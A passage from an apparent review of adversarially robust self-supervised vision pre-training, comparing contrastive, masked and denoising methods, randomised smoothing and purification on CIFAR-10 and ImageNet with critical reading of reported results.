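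ACL works well only if the network normalises clean and attacked images separately. A batch-normalisation layer rescales each feature by its mean and variance, then applies a learned scale and shift. Attacked images produce features with different means and variances from clean ones, so shared statistics fit both poorly. Jiang and colleagues therefore keep two sets of normalisation parameters, one for each type of image, and share all other weights. With a single set, the dual stream's robust accuracy after fine-tuning drops from 52.82% to 40.10%, and its clean accuracy from 82.19% to 73.15%.

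They also froze the dual-stream encoder and trained a linear classifier on clean images. With the normalisation parameters for clean images, the classifier had 91.02% clean accuracy and 0.20% robust accuracy. With those for attacked images, it had 79.76% and 30.31%. The convolutional weights were identical, so the robustness doesn't come from them alone. A user who loads the normalisation parameters for clean images gets an encoder about as fragile as SimCLR.

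#### Training with 1% of the labels

ACL's strongest result is on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the labels. Jiang and colleagues first trained an ordinary classifier on the labelled images, starting from the ACL encoder. They used this classifier to guess labels for the remaining images, then adversarially trained on the full set. Robust accuracy was 50.67%, compared with 37.75% with Selfie pre-training and 30.46% for UAT++, a semi-supervised method without pre-training. With 10% of the labels, the advantage almost disappears (51.09% against 50.43%).

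ACL pre-training seems to help by improving guesses of the training labels, not by making features more stable. With 1% of the labels, the classifier built on ACL guessed 86.73% of the training labels correctly, compared with 37.67% for the one without pre-training. Contrastive learning in general does well with few labels, so an ordinary contrastive encoder might have guessed about as well, though Jiang and colleagues don't report that test.

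### AdvCL and the problem of the cropped image

RoCL and ACL both attack images after cropping and recolouring them, but a real attacker alters the whole picture. Fan and colleagues saw this as a mismatch between training and testing. They also worried that telling individual images apart is too different from telling classes apart, so that robustness in one task might not carry over to the other. Their method, AdvCL, makes three changes:

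- It attacks the original image and uses the result as a third view, alongside two clean augmented ones.
- It adds a fourth view that contains only the fine detail of the image (its high spatial frequencies).
- It sorts the training images into clusters with the help of another pre-trained encoder, and adversarially trains the network to predict the cluster.

Attacking the original image accounts for most of the improvement. Under PGD with a frozen encoder, the best version that attacked the augmented views had 43.51% robust accuracy, and attacking the original image instead raised this to 50.19%. Adding the fine-detail view brought it to 50.45%. The full method without clusters still had 48.89%.

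Under AutoAttack, AdvCL's advantage over ACL falls from 7.58 points to 3.44 (42.57% against 39.13%), and its advantage over the supervised encoder falls from about six points to 0.35. AdvCL also took its clusters from an encoder pre-trained on ImageNet, which ACL did not have. Luo, Wang and Wang (2023), in *Rethinking the Effect of Data Augmentation in Adversarial Contrastive Learning*, replaced that encoder with one trained on CIFAR-10 alone and measured 37.46% under AutoAttack, no better than ACL.

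Fan and colleagues had tried a similar replacement and found that it made almost no difference under PGD. The stronger attack can't be the whole explanation, because clean accuracy was also different, at about 80% in their test and 73% in the later one, so the training runs must have differed. One possible cause is overfitting. Yu, Lou and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Asymmetric InfoNCE*, observed it when they trained AdvCL for the recommended 1,000 epochs, and they got better results by stopping at 400.

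### When the attacked image resembles another image

Yu and colleagues identified a conflict in the contrastive loss. Suppose an attack alters a picture of a horse so that its features are close to those of a truck in the same batch. The loss pulls the clean horse towards the attacked copy, and therefore towards the truck, while also pushing it away from the truck. They call this problem identity confusion.

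Cropping and recolouring usually leave an image recognisable, but an adversarial perturbation is chosen to make the encoder confuse the image with another. This is a serious problem for the simple version of the invariance view, which treats an attack as one more change to ignore.

The asymmetric InfoNCE loss changes how much the features of a clean image and its attacked copy each move towards the other. The clean image's share of the movement is set by α, which is 0.5 in ordinary InfoNCE. With a smaller α, the attacked copy moves more and the clean image moves less. At α = 1, when only the clean images moved, the features of all images collapsed to a single point, which is good evidence that attacked copies pull clean images towards one another. The method can also push attacked copies more strongly away from other images they have come to resemble.

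With both changes and a frozen encoder, RoCL's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 38.98% to 42.96%, and AdvCL's from 51.00% to 52.65%. After full adversarial fine-tuning, AdvCL's gain shrank to 0.39 points. These comparisons use 20-step PGD. AdvCL lost about eight points when Fan and colleagues switched from PGD to AutoAttack, so a PGD gain of one or two points is weak evidence that one version is more robust than the other.

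### Strong augmentation hurts robustness

Luo and colleagues found a more basic conflict between contrastive learning, which needs strong augmentation, and adversarial training, which works worse with it. Contrastive learning needs it because heavy cropping and recolouring make views of different horses, for example, look alike, which encourages the encoder to group horses together. With weak augmentation, SimCLR's accuracy drops severely. Luo and colleagues give two reasons why strong augmentation harms adversarial training.

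One problem is that contrastive augmentation makes training images look unlike test images. By one measure, the gap between the two is six times as large as with the small shifts and flips used in supervised adversarial training. An encoder may learn to resist attacks on tiny, discoloured crops but not on whole images.

Strong augmentation can also make images from different classes identical. With mild augmentation, any two CIFAR-10 training images from different classes differ by more than 16/255 in at least one pixel value. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 therefore can't turn both into the same picture, and a perfectly robust classifier of the training set is possible. With strong augmentation, a crop from the black corner of a bird photograph can match one from the black corner of a cat photograph, so the smallest difference is close to zero and no encoder can keep the two classes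 apart under attack.

Moderate augmentation helps somewhat. Luo and colleagues define an augmentation strength s, where s = 1 is the usual contrastive augmentation and s = 0 leaves only horizontal flips. A crop may keep as little as 10% of the image at full strength, but keeps at least 55% at s = 0.5. Halving the strength raised ACL's robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 37.62% to 41.79%, still below the 46.23% achieved by supervised adversarial training.

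Their method, DynACL, starts with strong augmentation and weakens it during training:

$$s(t) = 1 - \left\lfloor \frac{t}{K} \right\rfloor \frac{K}{T}$$

t is the current epoch, T is the total number of epochs, and K is the number of epochs between changes. With T = 1,000 and K = 50, the strength drops by 0.05 every 50 epochs. The encoder therefore first learns to group images, and later to resist attacks on images that look like those in the test set. Over the same period, the weight on the clean loss falls from 1 to about a third, and the weight on the attacked loss rises to about five thirds.

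DynACL++ adds a short final stage that clusters the training images by their clean features, treats the clusters as labels, and adversarially trains the network to predict them. The table gives AutoAttack results from Luo and colleagues for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The first two columns are for a frozen encoder with a linear classifier trained on clean images.

| Pre-training | Clean, frozen | Robust, frozen | Robust after full adversarial fine-tuning |
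|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised adversarial training | 84.35% | 46.23% | 48.96% |
| RoCL | 77.90% | 26.12% | 45.02% |
| ACL | 79.32% | 37.62% | 49.46% |
| AdvCL, CIFAR-10 only | 73.23% | 37.46% | 48.58% |
| AdvCL, with ImageNet encoder | 80.85% | 42.57% | 49.97% |
| DynACL | 77.41% | 45.04% | 50.54% |
| DynACL++ | 79.81% | 46.46% | 50.31% |

DynACL++ was the first of these methods to beat plain supervised adversarial training with a frozen encoder, though only by 0.23 points. It still trailed on CIFAR-100 (20.05% against 23.27%) but was far ahead on STL-10 (47.21% against 29.21%), probably because STL-10 has many more unlabelled images than labelled ones. Full adversarial fine-tuning narrows the spread among the self-supervised methods from about 20 points with a frozen encoder to less than six, so a large improvement in pre-training can make little difference to someone who will fine-tune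 the whole network.

Cluster labels account for much of the gain in robustness. Adding the final stage to plain ACL, without weakening the augmentation, raised robust accuracy from 37.62% to 43.24%. That stage is much like supervised adversarial training, but with labels derived from contrastive learning.

DynACL also seems less prone to overfitting. Its robust accuracy kept rising through 2,000 epochs of pre-training, whereas accuracy under supervised adversarial training peaked near epoch 100 and then fell by about 12 points. Reduced overfitting was also the better explanation for the gains from rotation prediction, so it may account for part of the benefit here.

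### DeACL: learn the features first, then make them robust

If contrastive learning and adversarial training need different settings, they don't have to happen together. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Decoupled Adversarial Contrastive Learning for Self-supervised Adversarial Robustness*, split them into two stages. Their method, DeACL, first trains an ordinary SimCLR encoder. It then freezes this encoder as a teacher and trains a second encoder, the student, to reproduce its features and keep them stable under attack:

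$$L = d\big(f_S(x),\, f_T(x)\big) + 2\,d\big(f_S(x'),\, f_S(x)\big)$$

Here f_T is the teacher, f_S is the student, and d is a distance based on cosine similarity. The attacked image x′ comes from five steps of PGD, which push the student's features away from the teacher's features for the clean image. The loss has the same structure as TRADES, with the teacher's features in place of labels.

The split also saves computation. If self-supervised learning needs 10 times as many iterations as ordinary supervised training, and adversarial training makes each iteration take six times as much computation, then doing both at once takes about 60 times as much computation as ordinary training. Doing one after the other takes about 16 times as much.

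With a frozen encoder, DeACL had 45.31% robust accuracy under AutoAttack and 80.17% clean accuracy. DynACL was about as robust but had lower clean accuracy. Starting the student from random weights instead of the teacher's lowered DeACL's robust accuracy only slightly, to 44.63%. *Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks* (2024) adopted DeACL as the state-of-the-art way to make an existing encoder robust, partly because it takes much less compute than adversarial training from scratch.

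DeACL casts doubt on the idea that attacks belong among the views of contrastive learning. Its teacher is trained without attacked images and is presumably as fragile as any SimCLR encoder. The contrastive stage provides good targets, and the robustness comes from ordinary adversarial training towards them. Invariance to attacks still matters, since the second term of the loss encourages it, but the encoder doesn't have to learn it along with invariance to cropping and colour.

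### Training on fewer images

In *Efficient Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Robustness-Aware Coreset Selection*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reduce the computation needed for ACL and DynACL by training on a selected subset of the images, or coreset. They measure robustness without labels, by the distance between an image's features before and after the worst attack PGD can find. They then look for the subset that will most reduce this distance on a small set of held-out images.

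Trying every subset is infeasible, so the method chooses one batch at a time. For each batch, it computes the dot product between the gradient of the ACL loss and the gradient of the held-out distance. A training step on the batch with the largest dot product should reduce the distance most, so the method adds that batch to the subset, takes the step, and repeats.

Pre-training became about four times as fast, with a small loss of robustness when the researchers transferred the encoders from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 and STL-10. The selected subsets consistently beat random ones. The speed-up also let them run ACL on the full ImageNet-1K dataset of more than a million images, which they believe nobody had done before.

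### Attacking only original images

*3SAT* (Fang, He and colleagues, AAAI 2025) returns to AdvCL's most useful change. It attacks only the original image and uses augmented views only for ordinary self-supervised learning. The self-supervised part is BYOL, which has no negatives and trains the encoder to predict the features that a slowly updated copy of itself gives to another view. The adversarial part makes the features of the original image and its attacked copy more similar.

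On their own, these two images are so alike that the encoder can match them by giving every image nearly the same features. Early experiments collapsed in this way. Fang and colleagues therefore increase the weight of the adversarial part gradually from zero. They also drop the separate normalisation parameters, which they blame for weaker features. These parameters also don't apply to vision transformers, which have no batch normalisation. Because each step needs one attacked image instead of two, pre-training took 14.3 hours on one graphics card, compared with 29.4 for DynACL.

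On CIFAR-10, 3SAT has 49.73% robust accuracy under AutoAttack and 89.14% clean accuracy with a frozen encoder and a linear classifier trained on clean images. The earlier self-supervised methods it was compared with reach at most 45.17% robust accuracy and 79.32% clean accuracy. This large improvement fits the earlier evidence that attacking augmented images is a mistake.

The result after full adversarial fine-tuning is much harder to believe. Fang and colleagues report 66.79% robust accuracy and 93.55% clean accuracy for a ResNet-18. The other pre-training methods in their table reach only 45% to 51% robust accuracy, and the best supervised result they cite for the same network is 55.54%. Changing the starting weights would have to add about 16 points of robustness over the next-best pre-training method while almost eliminating the usual loss of clean accuracy. The table also contains at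 least one error. It lists RoCL at 8.72% with an adversarially trained linear classifier, which is RoCL's score on CIFAR-100, while Luo and colleagues report 29.69%. An attack adapted to the fine-tuned model would be the obvious check.

Apart from that figure, contrastive pre-training gives a ResNet-18 about 50% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, roughly the same as good supervised adversarial training. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74% with larger networks and far more training images, without a contrastive task. In 2026 the best-supported reason to use contrastive pre-training is therefore a shortage of labels. With 1% of the CIFAR-10 labels, DynACL++ had 46.95% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, only two points less than supervised adversarial training followed by full adversarial fine-tuning with all the labels.

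## Masked and denoising pre-training

Masked and denoising methods train a network to undo an alteration by comparing its output with the original image. Contrastive methods compare altered images with one another, which only trains the network to ignore the alteration. According to the denoising view, learning to undo alterations could make a network robust. The parts of a natural image depend on one another. For example, a patch of sky usually has more sky beside it, and a horse's head implies a body. Damage such as noise doesn't fit these patterns, so a network that restores images has to use the patterns to remove the damage. An adversarial perturbation is a faint kind of damage, so a network that can restore a picture that noise has made unrecognisable ought to cope with a change of eight brightness levels.

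The obvious worry is that an attacker chooses the perturbation deliberately, so practice on random damage may not carry over.

In *Revisiting Role of Autoencoders in Adversarial Settings*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2020) tried an early form of the idea by placing an autoencoder in front of an ordinary classifier and attacking the two together. An autoencoder has an encoder that compresses an image into features and a decoder that rebuilds the image from them. Robust accuracy under PGD rose from 30.63% to 71.24% on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, at 20/255, but only from 2.58% to 5.14% on CIFAR-10 at 5/255. They suggest that autoencoder features resist attack because they are learned without class information, which is what attacks exploit. The CIFAR-10 result gives this little support, but their autoencoder was trained only to copy undamaged images, so it was not trained to remove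 damage.

### The masked autoencoder

Kaiming He and colleagues' masked autoencoder, or MAE, gives the network damage to repair. It uses a vision transformer (ViT), a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. For an ImageNet photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, a training step works like this:

1. Cut the image into 196 square patches of 16 × 16 pixels.
2. Remove 147 of them (75%), chosen at random.
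3. Run the encoder on the other 49, along with their positions in the image.
4. Put the resulting features back in position, and fill every gap with the same learned vector, the mask token, which marks a patch to predict.
5. Run a small decoder on the full sequence to predict the missing pixels.
6. Update both networks to reduce the squared error on the hidden patches.

With M for the set of hidden patches and x̂ for the prediction, the loss is

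$$L_{\mathrm{MAE}} = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i \in M} \|\hat{x}_i - x_i\|^2$$

After pre-training, users normally discard the decoder.

The high masking rate matters because neighbouring parts of an image are so alike that a network could fill small gaps by copying their surroundings. According to *Robust Representation Learning in Masked Autoencoders* (2026), hiding most of the image pushes the network to learn its global structure instead. The high masking rate also reduces the computation needed for pre-training, since the encoder processes only a quarter of the patches.

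However, MAE departs from the denoising view by giving the encoder only intact patches. Training therefore doesn't discourage the network from relying on exact pixel values, which an attacker can change. A plain MAE encoder fine-tuned on clean images has almost no robust accuracy. The variants below try to fix this by also corrupting the visible pixels or by changing what the network predicts.

### Noisy image modelling

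You, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Pretrained Features*, kept MAE's architecture and training recipe but replaced the missing patches with random noise on every pixel. Their noisy image modelling (NIM) trains an encoder f and a decoder g to solve

$$\min_{f,\,g}\; \mathbb{E}\; D\big(g(f(x+\sigma\epsilon)),\, x\big)$$

Here ε is standard Gaussian noise, σ is the noise level, measured in brightness levels, and D measures the distance between two images. σ is drawn at random for each image, mostly near 75, because a network trained at a single noise level restores images poorly at any other.

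They also argue that this task makes the features themselves insensitive to noise. Suppose a second decoder g′ could rebuild the clean image x from its features f(x). Then g′(f(x)) could replace x in the loss, and training would reduce a kind of distance between the features of the noisy image and those of the clean one. But this distance compares the features only after two different decoders have processed them. If g removes the noise and f doesn't, the distance can be zero even though the features are far apart.

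You et al. fine-tuned two ViT-B encoders, one pre-trained with NIM and the other with MAE, on clean ImageNet images. Each has about 87 million weights. They then attacked both models with perturbations of up to 4/255. Under PGD, the NIM model had 0.31% robust accuracy and the MAE model had 0.25%. Under AutoAttack, both had 0%.

Their defence, De³, therefore keeps the decoder. It adds fresh noise to an incoming image, restores the image with the pre-trained encoder and decoder, and passes the result to a classifier fine-tuned on restored images. Noise with σ = 140 is 35 times the attacker's budget, so it should mask the perturbation, and the encoder and decoder should then remove both. The table gives the results for the MAE-based version.

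| Pre-training | Defence | Clean accuracy | PGD, 10 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | None | 83.05% | 0.25% | 0.00% |
| NIM | None | 82.58% | 0.31% | 0.00% |
| MAE | Hide 75% of patches and restore | 44.96% | 11.58% | 2.58% |
| NIM | Add noise of 70 and restore | 78.68% | 34.61% | 23.24% |
| NIM | Add noise of 140 and restore | 70.69% | 39.82% | 33.70% |
| None | Adversarial training | 56.97% | 24.25% | 19.50% |
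| MAE | Adversarial training | 69.67% | 39.65% | 34.56% |
| NIM | Adversarial training | 69.28% | 39.97% | 34.84% |

Robustness depends heavily on the model that restores the image and on the type of corruption it was trained to undo. Masking and reconstructing patches destroys too much of the image and leaves the attack in place on the visible patches. With noise, a user can also trade clean accuracy for robustness at test time by changing the noise level σ, without training a new model.

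Some of the gain disappears under AutoAttack, which is a stronger attack than PGD. With noise of 70, robust accuracy is a third lower under AutoAttack than under PGD. With noise of 140, it is about six points lower, not much more than the five points that the adversarially trained models lose. You et al. rightly used the version of AutoAttack meant for randomised defences, but no standard attack is dependable against such defences, so the 33.70% is less certain than the 34.56% below it.

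The last two rows are the most informative about pre-training. After adversarial training, the two encoders are only 0.28 points apart under AutoAttack. Denoising pre-training gives no visible advantage over masked pre-training, so NIM's benefit comes from running the restorer at test time, not from better features. Both encoders beat random initialisation by about 15 points, but adversarial training lasted only 20 epochs, which is very short for a vision transformer starting from random weights.

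### Adversarial masked pre-training

If random noise is the wrong kind of practice, the natural next step is to train on the attacker's kind. Qi and Shah write adversarial masked pre-training as a min-max problem, where x^m is the masked image:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_x \; \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L_{\mathrm{MAE}}(x^m + \delta,\, x)$$

PGD perturbs the visible patches to maximize the network's reconstruction error. The target is still the clean image, so the network has to reconstruct the hidden patches from misleading visible ones. In another version, a second network chooses the most damaging patches to hide. This version needs safeguards because that network could make the task meaningless by hiding the whole image or none of it.

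Huang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Masked Autoencoders via Test-time Frequency-domain Prompting*, tested the perturbation version on ImageNet with four attack steps, then fine-tuned on clean images. At a budget of only 1/255, robust accuracy rose from 1.9% to 8.4% under PGD but stayed at 0.0% under AutoAttack.

Changing the target worked slightly better than attacking the input. Huang and colleagues argue that predicting raw pixels makes a network use capacity on fine detail that recognition doesn't need, and that adversarial perturbations mostly disturb this detail. They therefore added a second loss, which compares the restored patches with the originals in the feature space of another pre-trained network. This raised robust accuracy to 9.3% under PGD and 2.3% under AutoAttack, and clean accuracy from 83.6% to 83.9%. The improvement fits their argument,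 but 2.3% at such a small perturbation budget is too low to be useful.

*AEMIM* (2024) changes the attack so that it perturbs the image to move the encoder's features as far as possible from those of the clean image, ignoring the reconstruction. Users discard the decoder after pre-training, so there is little reason to attack it, and leaving it out makes the attack faster. The method also uses separate small sets of weights for clean and attacked images and shares the rest, much as ACL, the contrastive method, keeps separate normalisation parameters for them.

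Results are better when adversarial fine-tuning follows pre-training. *Poster* (2023) introduced a method of this type, Adv-MAE, and found that on CIFAR-10 it raised accuracy under attack by 3.46 points and clean accuracy by 4.94 points over non-adversarial pre-training. On Tiny ImageNet, the gains were 1.12 and 1.74 points.

### MIMIR and its information penalty

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *MIMIR*, start from the same recipe. Their method attacks the image, hides 75% of its patches, and trains the network to reconstruct the clean original. The attack takes a single step, which keeps pre-training cheap. They then add a penalty on how much the features z reveal about the attacked image:

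$$L = \|x_{\mathrm{re}} - x\|^2 + \lambda\, I(x+\delta,\, z)$$

Here x_re is the reconstruction, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and I is mutual information.

The mutual information between two quantities is how much learning one reduces uncertainty about the other. In symbols, I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y), where H measures uncertainty in bits. Suppose an image is equally likely to be any of four pictures, so that identifying it takes two bits. If the features narrow it down to two pictures, one bit of uncertainty remains and the mutual information is one bit. The mutual information is two bits if the features identify the picture exactly, and zero if they are the same for all four pictures.

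Nobody can compute this exactly for real images and features, so MIMIR uses a substitute called HSIC, which roughly measures whether similar input images also have similar features.

#### Why penalise information about the input?

The informal argument treats the perturbation δ as independent of the image x. The information in the features then splits into two parts:

$$I(x+\delta,\, z) = I(x, z) + I(\delta, z)$$

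Accurate reconstruction keeps the first part high, because the features must describe the clean image. If the penalty lowers the total, the reduction has to come from the second part, which is what the features retain about the attack. (Strictly, the left side can be larger than the right, but the argument survives, because a low total still limits the second part.)

The assumption that the perturbation is independent of the image is harder to defend, because PGD computes each perturbation from the image it attacks, and so does MIMIR's own training. Xu and colleagues call the assumption mild for universal perturbations, where one pattern fools a model on many images.

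They also give a formal argument. Take an ordinary, fragile classifier and let p_e be the probability that it assigns different labels to the attacked image and to the reconstruction. The attack has presumably fooled this classifier, so a good reconstruction should change its answer, and p_e should be high. For C classes, with F(x+δ) as the label of the attacked image, they prove that

$$I(x+\delta, z) \;\ge\; H(F(x+\delta)) - H_b(p_e) - p_e \log_2(C-1)$$

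H_b(p_e) is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no event with probability p_e. With ten equally likely classes, the right side is 3.32 bits when p_e is 0, about 0.74 bits when p_e is 0.5, and zero when p_e is 0.9. A network whose features carry almost no information about the attacked image must therefore have a high p_e.

That is true but seems to have little bearing on MIMIR. Features that let a decoder rebuild a photograph must carry far more than 3.32 bits about it, and above that level the bound allows any p_e, including zero. Xu and colleagues also derive an upper bound that ties lower information to higher p_e, but only by assuming that the features carry about as much information as the reconstruction shares with a single predicted label. A high p_e also doesn't mean that the reconstruction is right, since a decoder that produced unrelated pictures would reach 0.9 too.

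#### How much the penalty adds

Xu and colleagues isolated the penalty's effect by comparing MIMIR with the same pre-training without the penalty. The CIFAR-10 columns are for a very small transformer at 8/255, and the ImageNet columns are for ViT-S (about 22 million weights) at 4/255. All models had adversarial fine-tuning.

| Pre-training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, PGD | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, AutoAttack |
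|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 66.02% | 31.40% |
| MAE | 69.02% | 42.31% | 69.98% | 35.64% |
| MAE with attacked inputs | 74.69% | 46.28% | 69.96% | 36.90% |
| MIMIR | 76.30% | 47.60% | 70.78% | 38.16% |

(On ImageNet, fine-tuning used one attack step for the first two rows and two for the others. With one step, MIMIR reaches 37.22%, and the version without the penalty breaks down.)

The penalty adds about 1.3 points on each dataset. This may overstate the gain on CIFAR-10, where the result is the best of six combinations of penalty strength and estimator. Only two of the six beat the version without a penalty, which reached 46.28%, and the strongest HSIC penalty lowered robust accuracy to 43.17%.

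Attacking the inputs helps more on CIFAR-10, by about four points. Xu and colleagues attribute this to a harder reconstruction task that produces better features in general. Training with a ten-step attack gave 45.77%, slightly less than with a one-step attack, which supports their explanation. If the benefit came from learning to resist attacks, the stronger attack should have helped more.

With longer fine-tuning and larger networks, MIMIR's figures are much higher. A ViT-S on CIFAR-10 had 26.17% robust accuracy under AutoAttack after adversarial training from scratch, 50.49% with MAE pre-training and 53.18% with MIMIR. Unlike many of the gains above, MIMIR's advantage over MAE is no smaller under AutoAttack (2.69 points) than under PGD (2.44). But MAE pre-training alone accounts for 24 of the 27 points that MIMIR gains over training from scratch. Xu and colleagues also used five million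 generated images in their CIFAR-10 experiments, so these figures are not comparable with those for contrastive pre-training.

On ImageNet, a ViT-B with MIMIR pre-training reached 54.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 50.30% for an earlier ViT-B with the same kind of adversarial fine-tuning. The advantage mostly disappears for Swin transformers, a convolutional network and transformers with a convolutional first stage, where MIMIR's results were between 0.62 points below and 0.42 points above the best earlier ones.

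Fine-tuning affects robustness more than the choice of masked pre-training method does. For ViT-S on ImageNet, replacing MAE with MIMIR raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.6 points, and fine-tuning with a stronger attack for 300 epochs instead of 100 raised it by another 8.9. When Xu and colleagues fine-tuned on clean CIFAR-10 images, robust accuracy under PGD was 0.28% with MIMIR pre-training and 0.29% with MAE.

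They also designed two attacks that assume the attacker knows the method. The first added the information penalty to the attacker's objective, and it lowered the robust accuracy of ViT-S on CIFAR-10 by only 0.3 points compared with ordinary PGD. The second attacked only the features and left accuracy at 78.41%, but this mostly shows that the attack was weak, since ordinary PGD reduced the same model's accuracy to 56.63%.

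### Randomised smoothing

Each robust accuracy reported so far is an upper bound that a better attack could lower. Denoising can avoid this problem when it is used with randomised smoothing, a method for which Jeremy Cohen and colleagues proved a robustness guarantee in 2019. *Denoising Masked Autoencoders Help Robust Classification* (Wu, Ye and colleagues, 2022) builds on this method.

Take any classifier f, add random noise to an image many times, and let f classify every noisy copy. The smoothed classifier g returns the class with the most votes:

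$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; P\big[f(x+\eta) = c\big], \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

A small perturbation barely changes the result because it shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly. The old and new distributions overlap heavily, so most of the votes must stay the same for any f.

Let p_A be the probability of the winning class and p_B that of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that no perturbation shorter than the certified radius R can change the winner:

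$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. In the worst case, all the other votes go to a single rival. Then p_B is 1 − p_A, and the formula becomes

$$R = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

Suppose σ is 0.5, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and 90% of the votes go to "horse". Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, so the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. A perturbation of length 0.3 could at worst reduce the vote for "horse" to about 75%, and one of length 0.64 could reduce it to 50%. If the runner-up had 5% of the votes, the radius would be 0.73.

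This radius limits the total length of the perturbation (its ℓ2 norm), not the change to each pixel. It covers a change of 0.64 to a single pixel value if the others stay the same. A perturbation of the same length spread evenly over the roughly 150,000 values of an ImageNet input changes each one by less than half a brightness level. The usual ImageNet attack can change every value by 4/255, which gives a length of about 6.1. The certificates below therefore don't cover that attack, and certified accuracies are not comparable with the AutoAttack figures above.

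Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier gets right with a certified radius of at least r. The probabilities are estimated from a finite number of votes, so the procedure uses a cautious lower limit for p_A. Wu and colleagues took 10,000 noisy copies of each ImageNet image and accepted a 0.1% chance of error. With these settings, even a unanimous vote gives a radius of only about 3.2σ, which is 0.8 for σ = 0.25. More noise allows larger radii but makes the images harder to classify.

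#### Denoised smoothing

Ordinary classifiers do badly on very noisy images, so their votes are split and their certified radii are small. The usual remedy is to train the classifier on noisy images. In 2020, Hadi Salman and colleagues proposed denoised smoothing, which puts a denoising network in front of an existing classifier and treats the two together as f, so the proof, which holds for any f, still applies.

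Nicholas Carlini and colleagues' *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) applied this to models that other people had already trained. The denoiser was a diffusion model, which learns to generate images by removing noise from them in stages. The classifier was BEiT, a transformer with masked pre-training. Wu and colleagues report certified accuracies of 71.1% at radius 0.5 and 54.3% at radius 1.0 for this combination on ImageNet. (Diffusion models can also clean attacked images without a vote, but the certificate then no longer applies.)

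De³ has the same structure. Its noise level of 140 is about 0.55 on a 0-to-1 scale, and voting over many noisy copies of an input would make it a smoothed classifier with certified radii.

#### The denoising masked autoencoder

Running a separate denoiser takes a lot of computation, and Carlini and colleagues' two networks have 857 million weights in total. Wu and colleagues wanted a single encoder that could handle noisy images directly. Their denoising masked autoencoder (DMAE) adds noise with σ = 0.25 to every pixel, hides 75% of the patches, and trains the network to restore the whole clean image. Unlike MAE, its loss also includes errors on the visible patches, since these are now noisy too. They keep the decoder small so that the encoder has to do most of the restoration, which addresses the weakness in the argument for noisy image modelling.

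They then attach a classification layer and fine-tune the whole encoder on noisy labelled images, with an extra loss that encourages consistent predictions across noise samples. This consistency loss comes from earlier work that did not use self-supervised pre-training. The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet, with the best noise level for each radius.

| Classifier | Weights (millions) | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | r = 2.0 | r = 3.0 |
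|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on noise (Cohen and colleagues) | 26 | 49.0% | 37.0% | 29.0% | 19.0% | 12.0% |
| Training on noise with consistency loss | 26 | 50.0% | 44.0% | 34.0% | 24.0% | 17.0% |
| Diffusion denoiser and BEiT | 857 | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| DMAE, ViT-B | 87 | 69.6% | 57.9% | 47.8% | 35.4% | 22.5% |
| DMAE, ViT-L | 304 | 73.6% | 64.6% | 53.7% | 41.5% | 27.5% |

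The larger DMAE did best at every radius, with about a third as many weights as the diffusion combination. The results on CIFAR-10 were more mixed. After 50 more epochs of pre-training on CIFAR-10 images, DMAE had 67.1% certified accuracy at radius 0.5, compared with 65.5% for Carlini and colleagues' method and 58.1% for the consistency loss without pre-training. At radius 1.0, DMAE had 37.7%, while the consistency loss alone had 37.8% with a network of 1.7 million weights.

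#### What does pre-training contribute to the certificate?

The certificate follows from averaging over noise. The proof treats f as a black box, so it applies equally to an encoder with self-supervised pre-training, a classifier trained only with labels and a network with random weights. Pre-training can help only by increasing the share of votes that go to the right class. At σ = 0.5, raising that share from 90% to 99% increases the certified radius from 0.64 to 1.16. But we can't tell from the formula whether the extra votes came from pre-training, a larger network or fine-tuning on noise.

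The ImageNet comparisons don't separate these causes very well. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned the larger DMAE with the same simple loss that Cohen and colleagues had used, and it reached 59.3% certified accuracy at radius 1.0, compared with 37.0% for the earlier network. But the DMAE was also almost twelve times as large and had a different architecture.

Their cleaner test froze MAE and DMAE encoders of the same size and trained only a linear classifier on top. With σ = 0.25, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 13.3% for MAE and 45.3% for DMAE, so denoising does produce features that tolerate noise better. But this tolerance doesn't extend far beyond the noise level used in pre-training. At σ = 1.0, the smoothed classifier got only 7.6% of unattacked images right with the frozen DMAE encoder, compared with 58.0% after full fine-tuning on noisy images.

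## Cleaning attacked images with generative models

Purification means passing an image through a restoring model before classifying it, as You and colleagues' defence De³ does. Most recent purifiers use a generative model. The idea is that an attack moves an image slightly outside the range of natural images, and that a model of natural images can bring it back. An ordinary classifier can then label the result without being retrained for each new attack.

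In purification, pre-training produces a separate generative model that cleans every image at test time. The classifier doesn't get its features or starting weights from pre-training, so good results from purification are not evidence that self-supervised features are robust. They help show whether what a model has learned about natural images can protect a classifier that is itself no more robust than before.

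### Purifiers before diffusion models

Two early purifiers relied on self-supervision. Muzammal Naseer and colleagues (2020) attacked training images without using labels, by disrupting the features that a deep network computes from them. According to *Divide and Conquer* (Pei, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), their method then projects the damaged images back to where their features resemble those of clean ones. Changhao Shi and colleagues (2021) instead used a pretext task at test time, adjusting the pixels of an incoming image to lower its self-supervised loss. They assumed that an attack on the classifier also disturbs the pretext task.

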